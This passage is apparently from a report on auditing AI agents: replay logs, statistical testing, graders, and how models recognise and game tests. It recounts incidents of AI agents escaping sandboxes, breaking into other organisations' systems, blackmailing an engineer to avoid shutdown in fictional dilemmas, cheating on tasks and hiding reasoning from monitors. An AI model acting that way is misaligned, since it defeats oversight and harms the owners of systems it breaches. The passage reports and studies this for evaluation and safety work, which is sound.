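Some people conclude from this variation that nobody can properly audit such systems. *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* argues that courts and regulators need to be able to reproduce a decision from the evidence that existed at the time, so the same record must always lead to the same outcome. If the same record could have led to a refund or a denial, running the agent again won't show how it reached its decision.

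The argument does not apply to systems that record every source of randomness. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software built on this idea. It stores each model and tool response, and during a replay it supplies the stored response instead of calling the model again. A strict mode also catches any step that depends on something outside the log, such as the computer's clock.

Recording everything about a run is hard. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. Under the settings they reconstructed, 42 runs matched the originals. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches without those resets were trivial. In 25 runs, the printed text differed in details of when logins expired, and at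 least 24 of those ended with the same data and the same test verdict. In four others, the printed text and verdict matched but the databases did not.

Two replays can pass every check and still behave differently afterwards. In one run, the agent had logged in 20 times. One replay gave it a new login token each time, the other gave it the same token throughout, and both passed every check. Liu and Lu then logged out in both replays and tried to add to a playlist using the first token. This worked in the replay with different tokens but failed in the other, because logging out had cancelled its only token.

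The records can also be wrong. In Khatchadourian's experiments, some logs listed the temperature as zero although the software had never sent the provider a temperature setting. Software that rewrote other logs had replaced the tools' outputs with empty lists. An auditor should therefore test a company's record-keeping before relying on it, for example by asking the company to replay a few decisions she picks.

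Auditing a system does not require replaying its decisions, so the claim that probabilistic systems cannot be audited is too strong. Banks cannot replay a loan officer's decision, but they audit loan officers by reading their files and checking samples of their cases. The paper itself distinguishes replay from the statistical audits common in science and finance. It is right that a company will struggle to defend a decision in court if it cannot reconstruct its agent's inputs and actions.

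Suppose the refund agent denied a customer's valid claim. A perfect replay of the log would show what the agent read and wrote, but not whether the denial was typical, because it only supplies the stored answer again. To find that out, the auditor has to give the model the same input many times. If it denies the claim in 19 of 1,000 runs, the customer was unlucky, but if it denies the claim in 990, the agent has a consistent fault that has probably affected other customers with similar claims.

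### A deterministic model would still be hard to test

If developers removed every source of randomness, the auditor would need to try each request only once. But she would still have far too many requests to try, and she could not safely infer the result of one from the result of another.

For many physical products, engineers can infer from one test how the product will behave in conditions they haven't tested. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a crash test. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30, because a slower crash involves smaller forces, so one test covers a range of speeds. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events, and changing one character of the input can produce a completely different output.

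Trained models can also pass a test for the wrong reason, like the classifier that recognised snow instead of wolves. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator checking that a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help", the toy can get full marks by refusing any request with that word. It could then tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asks without saying "help".

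A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input at once, but this is far out of reach for large models. According to Stanovsky and colleagues, even proving that a language model always starts its sentences with a capital letter belongs to a class of problems widely thought to have no efficient general solution.

They go too far in concluding that nobody can know whether a test of a model, however large, indicates how it will behave in future. The rule of three works without a theory of why the agent fails. If the auditor draws her 10,000 requests at random from those customers actually send, the 0.03% limit also holds for the next day's requests, as long as neither the customers nor the product changes. But without such a theory, she cannot extend the result to different requests, such as those from customers in a new country or from a fraudster.

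### Who marks the answers

All of this assumes that somebody can tell whether each test passed. Butler and Finelli noted that checking a program's answer often takes longer than producing it. Computers have become much faster since then, so Littlewood and Strigini revised their earlier emphasis in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Engineers can now simulate very long tests cheaply, and doubts about the equipment that runs and marks those tests matter more.

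Three million conversations are too many for any company to pay people to read carefully, so it will use software, often another language model, to grade most of them. Suppose this grader catches 90% of the agent's failures and misses the rest at random. The auditor can correct for the misses by dividing the upper limit on the failure rate by 0.9. Then 10,000 tests with no reported failures would be compatible with up to about 333 failures a day instead of 300.

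A grader's blind spots are much worse than its random mistakes. If the grader never notices when the agent pays the wrong person, three million passing marks are no evidence that the agent avoids that mistake. This is a danger when the grader and the agent are built on similar models, since they may share the same misunderstanding. The auditor can check for blind spots by inserting failures of her own and seeing whether the grader finds them, but she can insert only the kinds of failure she has thought of.

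Graders can also wrongly fail good answers, which takes up people's time. A grader that does this to one good answer in 1,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms in three million tests. Somebody has to check every flagged answer, because a single real failure among them would change the conclusion.

Even simple marking software can give misleading results. When Khatchadourian's program could not find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it recorded the last option on the list, which was "investigate" for one task and "quarantine" for the other. The logs do not record which decisions were defaults, so an agent that wrote nonsense every time could have looked perfectly consistent. Liu and Lu's four mismatched databases show a different problem. AppWorld's grader checks whether the agent met its task's requirements but does not check every change the agent made.

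For many tasks, people disagree about the right answer. Two experienced managers may disagree about whether a late claim deserves a refund. If they disagree on 5% of claims, an agent that matches the first manager 95% of the time may be making mistakes, or it may be deciding the rest as the second manager would. More tests would measure its agreement with the first manager more precisely but would not settle which manager is right. The company can reduce the problem by testing for things that nobody disputes, such as whether the money went to the person who placed the order.

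### Stopping early

Since marking is expensive, auditors rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They try a few cases, follow up whatever looks weak, and stop when they have seen enough, often after 10 to 50 cases. Ordinary statistical tests are not valid when used this way, because somebody who checks after every case whether the result is "significant" will eventually get a false alarm, even if nothing is wrong with the system.

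Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a developer claims that its system is right at least 85% of the time for every sizeable group of inputs. With an illustrative size of bet, the method works like this:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1.
2. She chooses a group that she suspects is weak, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the system will do badly. If the answer is wrong, her money grows by a factor of 2.33. If it is right, her money shrinks to 0.76 of what it was.
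3. She uses the result to choose her next group, and may stop whenever she likes.
4. If her money reaches $20, she reports that the system has failed.

The factors come from comparing a system that is right 65% of the time with one that is right 85% of the time: $0.35/0.15 \approx 2.33$ for a wrong answer and $0.65/0.85 \approx 0.76$ for a right one. If the system really is right 85% of the time, she breaks even on average, because $0.15 \times 2.33 + 0.85 \times 0.76 \approx 1$. If it does better than that, she loses on average. Somebody who starts with $1 and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however she bets and whenever she stops. The risk of a false alarm therefore never exceeds 5%.

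A real weakness shows up quickly. If the system gets five of the first ten cases wrong, the auditor has about $18, and one more wrong answer raises that to $42.

Passing a system is harder than failing it. To pass one, the auditor makes similar bets in the opposite direction, but only after using up an agreed number of tests looking for weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues prove that no method of this kind could usefully pass a system earlier, because the auditor's next idea might have exposed the fault. A pass shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a weak group. It supports a claim about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually have found any weak group that existed.

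One study tested its auditing method on a language model that extracts information about patients' lives, such as their housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given them in advance. In simulations with science questions, auditors that adapted as they went found weaknesses more often than those that followed a fixed plan. An auditor that was given the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 cases. The fixed plans often passed systems that had a weak group, and a customer could easily have mistaken that pass for proof that the system was sound.

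The experiments looked only for weak groups that made up at least 5% of inputs. For a product with a million conversations a day, 5% is 50,000 conversations, so a fault that affects one customer in a million would not have counted. The method also assumes that the marks are correct. If the auditor has to invent inputs, her conclusions apply to those inputs and only approximately to real ones. The auditors in these experiments were all computer programs, so we don't yet know how well the method works for human auditors.

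Betting also requires about as many clean tests as the rule of three. Suppose the auditor wants to reject the claim that the refund agent fails at least once in a million requests. Her boldest fair bet on each test loses everything if the agent fails and multiplies her money by $1/0.999999$ if it does not. She would reach $20 after about three million clean tests. For a failure that rare, she may learn more from checking that ordinary software caps what the agent can pay.

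## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

If 10,000 tests of the refund agent turn up no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.03%, but only for requests like those in the tests. Real customers may send requests of kinds that the testers hardly tried. The graders may also be unable to detect some failures, and the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use.

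### Conditions that tests rarely contain

Suppose the agent misreads dates written with the day first and wrongly denies every claim that contains one. The company wrote its tests in the United States, so only one test request in 10,000 has such a date. It then starts selling in Britain, and 5% of its real requests have one.

If a condition appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of test requests, the chance that $m$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Here the company has a $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%, chance of seeing no failures. It would then conclude that at most 300 of a million daily requests go wrong, and release an agent that fails on 50,000 of them. The rule of three still gives a correct bound for the test requests, whose failure rate is below 0.03%.

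*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) turns this problem into a general limit. It compares a safe model with one that behaves identically unless the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger is rare in tests but appears in a larger share $\delta$ of real requests. One example is a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and then sold to somebody who always drives in snow.

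If no test contains the trigger, the two models give the same results, so the tester cannot know which one she has. In the date example, the true failure rate is 0% for one and 5% for the other. If she estimates 0%, she may be five points out, and if she estimates 2.5%, she is 2.5 points out either way. Allowing for the chance that a test does contain the trigger, Srivastava proves that her average error, for at least one of the two models, is no smaller than

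$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

where $L$ is how much more harm the model does on a request with the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $L = 1$, this comes to 0.46 percentage points, or about 4,600 requests a day, however cleverly she analyses her results.

The proof assumes that the tester draws tests at random, which few testers do. Somebody would probably try British dates once the company planned to sell in Britain. Srivastava also considers testers who choose each test based on earlier results, but the limit for them is far weaker because it depends on how rare the trigger is in tests, not on how common it is in use. After 1,000 tests, the unavoidable error in the date example would be about 11,000 requests a day for random testing and only about 22 for chosen tests. Even that weaker limit assumes that triggers are scattered among the inputs with no pattern. Real faults usually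 follow a pattern, so an agent that misreads 3 April will probably misread 5 June too.

Srivastava can get a large error despite well-chosen tests only by assuming that the trigger works like a password that someone in real use knows and the tester cannot work out. This assumption fits sabotage better than an ordinary fault.

Srivastava gets a more hopeful result for a tester with white-box access. She uses a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity and flags when the trigger is present. To estimate the harm to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability $\eta$ of missing that target, it is enough to have

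$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from tests and as many from real use. The probe's quality, $\gamma$, is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. The rarity of the trigger in tests no longer appears in the formula.

But this tester gets samples of real requests, which the black-box testers did not have. Suppose her probe catches 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other requests, so that $\gamma = 0.8$. By the formula, she needs about 1.5 million real requests to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If she can mark the agent's answers to those requests, she could ignore the probe and count failures, which would take about 18,400 requests by the same kind of calculation. Much of the benefit therefore comes from seeing real use. The probe helps more when she can see what customers ask but cannot easily judge whether the answers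 harmed anyone.

Tests can also differ from use in form. Asking the model behind the refund agent whether it would pay a stranger is a poor substitute for giving the agent a payment tool and a convincing email from a thief. The model may answer "no" to the question and still make the payment, because the two situations give it different inputs and different available actions.

### When a product changes its customers

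Developers often train a model on some old records and test it on the rest. This train-test method works well if future cases resemble the old ones. But unlike a weather forecast, which does not change the weather, a product that makes decisions about people can change how they behave.

Suppose 1% of last year's claims mentioned a lawyer, and 95% of those were valid. The refund agent learns to pay such claims without checking them. On last year's records, this causes errors in only 0.05% of claims. After launch, customers notice that mentioning a lawyer gets them a refund. Soon 20% of claims mention one, half of those are invalid, and the agent wrongly pays 10% of all claims.

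Testing the agent on more of last year's records would not have helped, because nobody had a reason to use this trick before the agent existed. The company could learn more by releasing the agent to a few customers first, though the trick might take months to spread, and customers in the trial could tell people outside it. The same problem can affect products that decide on loans, jobs or school places, since applicants have good reason to find out what works.

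### What an evaluator can tell apart

Tests drawn from exactly the right situations still fail if the evaluator cannot see the relevant difference. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory on this point. The theory partitions all possible inputs into groups, with two inputs in the same group if a given observer cannot tell them apart. The observer must give the same verdict on every input in a group, because she perceives nothing that would justify treating them differently.

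Suppose an evaluator reads order numbers in a font that makes the letter O look like a zero, so she can't tell "1O7" from "107". If the agent mixes them up and refunds the wrong order, she will mark the refund as correct, just as she would if the agent had refunded the right one. With a better font, she could send both numbers and expect two different answers. An agent that could not tell them apart would give the same answer twice.

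This makes the evidence lopsided. An evaluator can expose a distinction that the agent fails to draw if she draws it herself and tries both inputs. A pass shows only that the agent distinguishes at least as much as she does, and it looks the same whether she is a good evaluator or one who sees too little. Mahran concludes that improving the evaluator can raise this limit, but pushing the model harder cannot.

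The same reasoning helps a company choose monitors. Suppose one monitor uses the refund agent's chats to distinguish valid claims from invalid ones, and another uses the payment log to check whether the money went to the customer or somebody else. Each sorts the agent's work into two groups, and together they sort it into four, including the one the company most wants to find, valid claims paid to the wrong person. Adding five more monitors that see only the chats would not distinguish any more groups.

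Mahran's theory covers only what an observer can distinguish, and an agent that can tell two orders apart may still refund the wrong one. Under the theory, an evaluator who can make finer distinctions than an agent will detect the agent's failure to distinguish inputs, but only if she tries the right pair, and nobody can try every pair.

### How often models recognise a test

A model may be able to tell whether it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. By 2025, leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not quite as well as people could.

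One way to measure whether models recognise tests is to count how often they write in their reasoning that they may be in one. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, reports a similar rise within the training of one model, o3. It used alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The share of these in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training meant to improve its abilities. This stage came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the rate stayed at zero.

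The rise in awareness also depended on what was at stake in the scenario. In one test, awareness grew during training when OpenAI told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would stop its release, but not when OpenAI told it that scoring below the threshold would.

In June 2026, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several Chinese models could also detect safety tests and adjust their behaviour, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on evaluation awareness, but this score is not directly comparable with o3's, which comes from a different test. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it could not properly evaluate the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model was so aware of being tested.

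Counting how often models write about being graded can miss a lot. OpenAI's researchers found that o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, which they noticed only by reading many transcripts by hand. A model may also stop writing such thoughts down. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs late in the ability training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or to leave its reasons out of what it wrote.

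### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In another of OpenAI's tests, o3 answered a survey in private and then had to copy its answers for a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if the answers showed too much interest in power. Over training, o3 reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started.

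To show that awareness of being tested matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and the comparison used only one task. Still, testing Fable 5.2 only with that line would have greatly underestimated how often it cheated without it.

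Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for.

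Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct aim moved its success rate a long way, and telling it a wrong aim moved the rate a long way in the opposite direction. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the swing was as large as 74 percentage points, according to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*. One possible explanation is that an agent that takes a locked account for a test of persistence tries to get round the lock, whereas with a real customer it would stop and ask.

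This may fit with the Fable results. The line that peralice added also revealed part of the test's aim by describing what the benchmark measured. A regulator therefore cannot correct a safety score by subtracting a fixed amount for awareness, since the score may be too high or too low depending on what aim the model inferred.

Models can also distort a score by exploiting the test. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability therefore depended heavily on how it found and counted such runs. The cheating may be more informative than the score for somebody deciding whether to use the model as a coding agent, since an agent that breaks a test's rules to finish a task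 may also break a customer's rules. METR cautions that the instructions in its test software can affect how often models cheat.

### Testing as a game

Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use game theory to analyse tests of AI systems that may understand their situation and reason strategically. A small example shows why that matters. Suppose an agent would gain $G$ by misbehaving in real use. If it misbehaves in a test, its developer withdraws it, and it loses the value $V$ that it places on staying in use. If it thinks there is a probability $p$ that it is in a test, misbehaving pays only when $(1-p)G > pV$, which means

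$$p < \frac{G}{G+V}$$

If $V$ is nine times $G$, the agent behaves well whenever it estimates the chance that it is being tested at more than 10%. A developer could therefore make it behave well by making more than a tenth of its tasks tests, as long as the agent could not tell which ones. If the agent can always tell, it behaves well in every test and badly in every real task, so its test results are no evidence of how it will behave in use, however many tests it passes.

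The more an agent could gain by misbehaving, the surer it must be that it is in a test before it will behave well. If it could gain 999 times as much as it stands to lose, it would behave well only if it were more than 99.9% sure. Secret testing is therefore better at deterring small, repeated misbehaviour than a single large theft. It also cannot distinguish an agent with good aims from one that is only cautious, though customers would be equally safe with either while the tests continued.

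Today's models may be less careful than the players in the game. OpenAI found that o3 sometimes classified its situation as training and sometimes as a test. In some cases it correctly identified an alignment test but wrongly concluded that obedience would earn the reward. The game is more useful as a worst case for designing tests than as a description of how a particular model behaves.

### Making tests look like use

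The game suggests making tests and real tasks hard to tell apart. Ivanov, who has built tests that he says models could not distinguish from real use, argues that it hardly matters if models expect tests all the time. A model that suspects it is being tested even in real use has no reason to behave differently during tests.

Evidence on whether realism changes test results is mixed. In one benchmark, making the scenarios less realistic did not affect models' behaviour, but in a similar experiment by other researchers it did. Realism is also hardest to achieve in high-stakes scenarios, where it matters most. A tester can easily invent a believable refund claim, but a believable chance to steal $100 million needs a fake bank with working accounts, staff who answer messages and a history that holds up when checked. Even a perfectly realistic test can omit inputs that occur in use, such as British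 dates.

### Replaying and watching real use

Developers can test a model on real situations instead of invented ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a method for this. The researchers take recent conversations between customers and an older model, remove identifying details, and have the unreleased model continue them from the same starting point. Each kind of request then appears about as often as it does in real use, and the conversations contain few signs of a test.

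Models seem to rarely suspect that real conversations are tests. In samples of its own traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. A replay can still contain clues that suggest a test. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant noted that models mention a possible test when a tool returns an error or when a file has changed since they last looked at it. Models appear to do this in real use too, so it doesn't necessarily make the replay unrepresentative.

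Replaying past conversations works well for testing single answers but less well for testing agents. If the new refund agent asks a customer for a photograph and the old one never did, the record contains no photograph. Testers then have to simulate the customer's next message and everything the tools return, which raises the problem of realism again. Past conversations also don't include requests that people will make only once a more capable product exists.

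Outsiders rarely have private records like these. They could use public collections of conversations instead, but OpenAI warns that people's use of AI has changed so much in recent years that older conversations may not reveal the same failures, or may reveal them at different rates.

A company has to monitor its product after release to catch failures that depend on new customers or changed behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and use, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Monitoring after release can correct a bad prediction, but only after the agent has started dealing with real people.

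### Looking inside the model

Researchers with white-box access can look for test awareness that does not appear in the model's written output. They can find the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use, weaken it, and run the test again, much as the bias auditors did with gender. If the agent then starts paying strangers, its earlier clean record was misleading. If its behaviour doesn't change, that is some reassurance, though the researchers may have weakened the wrong pattern or only part of the right one.

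Mahran's limit also applies here, because a probe cannot show that a model fails to distinguish two cases if the probe itself treats them as the same. Training a model against a probe has the same risk as training it against its visible reasoning, since OpenAI warns that the model may only get better at avoiding detection. Researchers who want to use a probe to check a model therefore have reason to keep the probe out of that model's training.

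## How far developers control their systems today

In 2026, several companies published experiments and incident reports that give a fairly detailed picture of how much control they have over their models.

### Training, instructions, permissions and filters

Suppose the company that makes the refund agent wants it never to pay a stranger. The company could train the model on examples of an agent checking who is asking. Training changes the weights, so it can affect the model's behaviour in any situation, including ones the company never thought about. The company could instead add the rule to the instructions that its software puts in front of every customer's message. This takes minutes, but the model processes the instructions as more text and may not follow them.

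The company could also remove the agent's permission to pay new accounts, or add a filter, often a second model, that checks each request or planned payment and blocks those that look wrong. Training and instructions make the agent less likely to attempt a bad payment, while permissions and filters are meant to stop the attempt from succeeding.

All four can fail. The AI security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the November 2026 contest tested 24 models, and attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, someone making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Limits on an agent's tools can fail too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal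 use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool.

### Training a model not to blackmail people

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train Claude not to act this way.

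The researchers think the model misbehaved mostly because of a gap in its training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used chats in which the model had no tools, so it had learned how to behave in a conversation but not as an agent. In unfamiliar situations, it seems to have fallen back on patterns from the text it first learned from, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. When the researchers gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more often.

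The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it chose the unethical option in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
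| More examples with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right behaviour, in situations very like the tests, made surprisingly little difference by themselves. The explanations helped far more. The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though in them a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Their quality mattered a great deal. As the last step in producing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of unethical choices went back up to 19%.

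The researchers also ran a broader automated audit, which covered situations unlike the three tests. The model trained on advice showed the least misaligned behaviour overall, while training on imitations of the tests did not improve the audit results. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such imitations, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This kind of training is risky for a developer because it removes the test failures that would warn of misbehaviour but leaves most of the misbehaviour in place.

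Other methods also improved behavior in new situations. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training helped, even though the model did not need them.

These experiments used older models and fictional dilemmas, and fixing one kind of misbehaviour leaves others. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog have since described frontier models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Earlier stages of training can also affect a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical final training and found that they could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had learned from earlier. A company that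 buys a partly trained model and finishes training it therefore cannot tell from its own data what values the model will have.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*. Some training data generalizes well, but researchers find out which data does by trying many versions and measuring the effects, which they can do only in situations they have thought of.

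### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. It ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

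Gray Swan published the results in December 2026. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
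| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so frequent cheating is avoidable, and developers can do a lot to reduce it. The three Google models also cheated at very different rates, so a customer cannot judge a model by its developer.

Even at the best rate, that of GPT-6.2 Astra, the refund agent would cheat about 8,000 times a day if its million daily tasks resembled Gray Swan's scenarios. A model's rate also depends heavily on the task. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but in 34% of runs on the single task that peralice tried without telling the model about the benchmark. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of ability. The institute tested five models from OpenAI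 and Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for one of them, GPT-5.4, at 14.1% on hacking tasks with explicit rules.

Cawley (2026) reports the worry that a model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems. There is some evidence for this in an Anthropic study from August, which, according to InternetUA, found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a model that rarely cheats when little is at stake may still cheat when it has days to work on an impossible task. OpenAI's agents were in roughly that situation in July.

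### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. The test gives agents software with known weaknesses to exploit. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

The agents got out of the sandbox to look for the test answers online. They inferred that Hugging Face might host them, broke into its systems and copied four private collections of code.

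Part of the cause was the test itself. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Training had also rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident.

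OpenAI therefore failed to set the behaviour it wanted, and it did not predict that agents working on separate tasks would cooperate. It also missed several chances to detect the problem:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop.
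- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had crashed a shared service, staff found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the public internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.
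- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the test about five and a half hours later.
- **20 July:** The two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI employees had first seen agents reaching the internet about eight weeks before that connection was made. In early July, leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the message board. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led it to act sooner.

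OpenAI was better at stopping the agents once it knew what was happening, but its response was still slow and at first incomplete. In the hours between the alert on 19 July and the shutdown, agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. By 23 July, staff reported shutting down all work involving this family of models, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew about the break-in when it built or improved the system. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped a sandbox again, and that the company paused training for the second time in three months. The pause shows that OpenAI can stop its models, but the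 second escape suggests that its earlier repairs were not enough.

### Claude and the tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's most serious cases also began with hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions were to attack a target in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error connected Claude to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

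The danger in these cases was that a model could treat real computers as part of a test, the reverse of the usual worry that models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes motivated reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively to justify the model's own actions. That would presumably include evidence that a target was real.

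Anthropic and its partner failed to control the setting in which Claude worked, and Anthropic was slow to notice what Claude had done. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and reported them on 30 July. The search missed some transcripts, which staff discovered only in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The runs had ended long before anybody knew about the incidents, so nobody could have stopped the agents.

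Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring only if Claude is good at spotting such cases, but METR's investigators had found that the AI agents they used for a similar job made errors.

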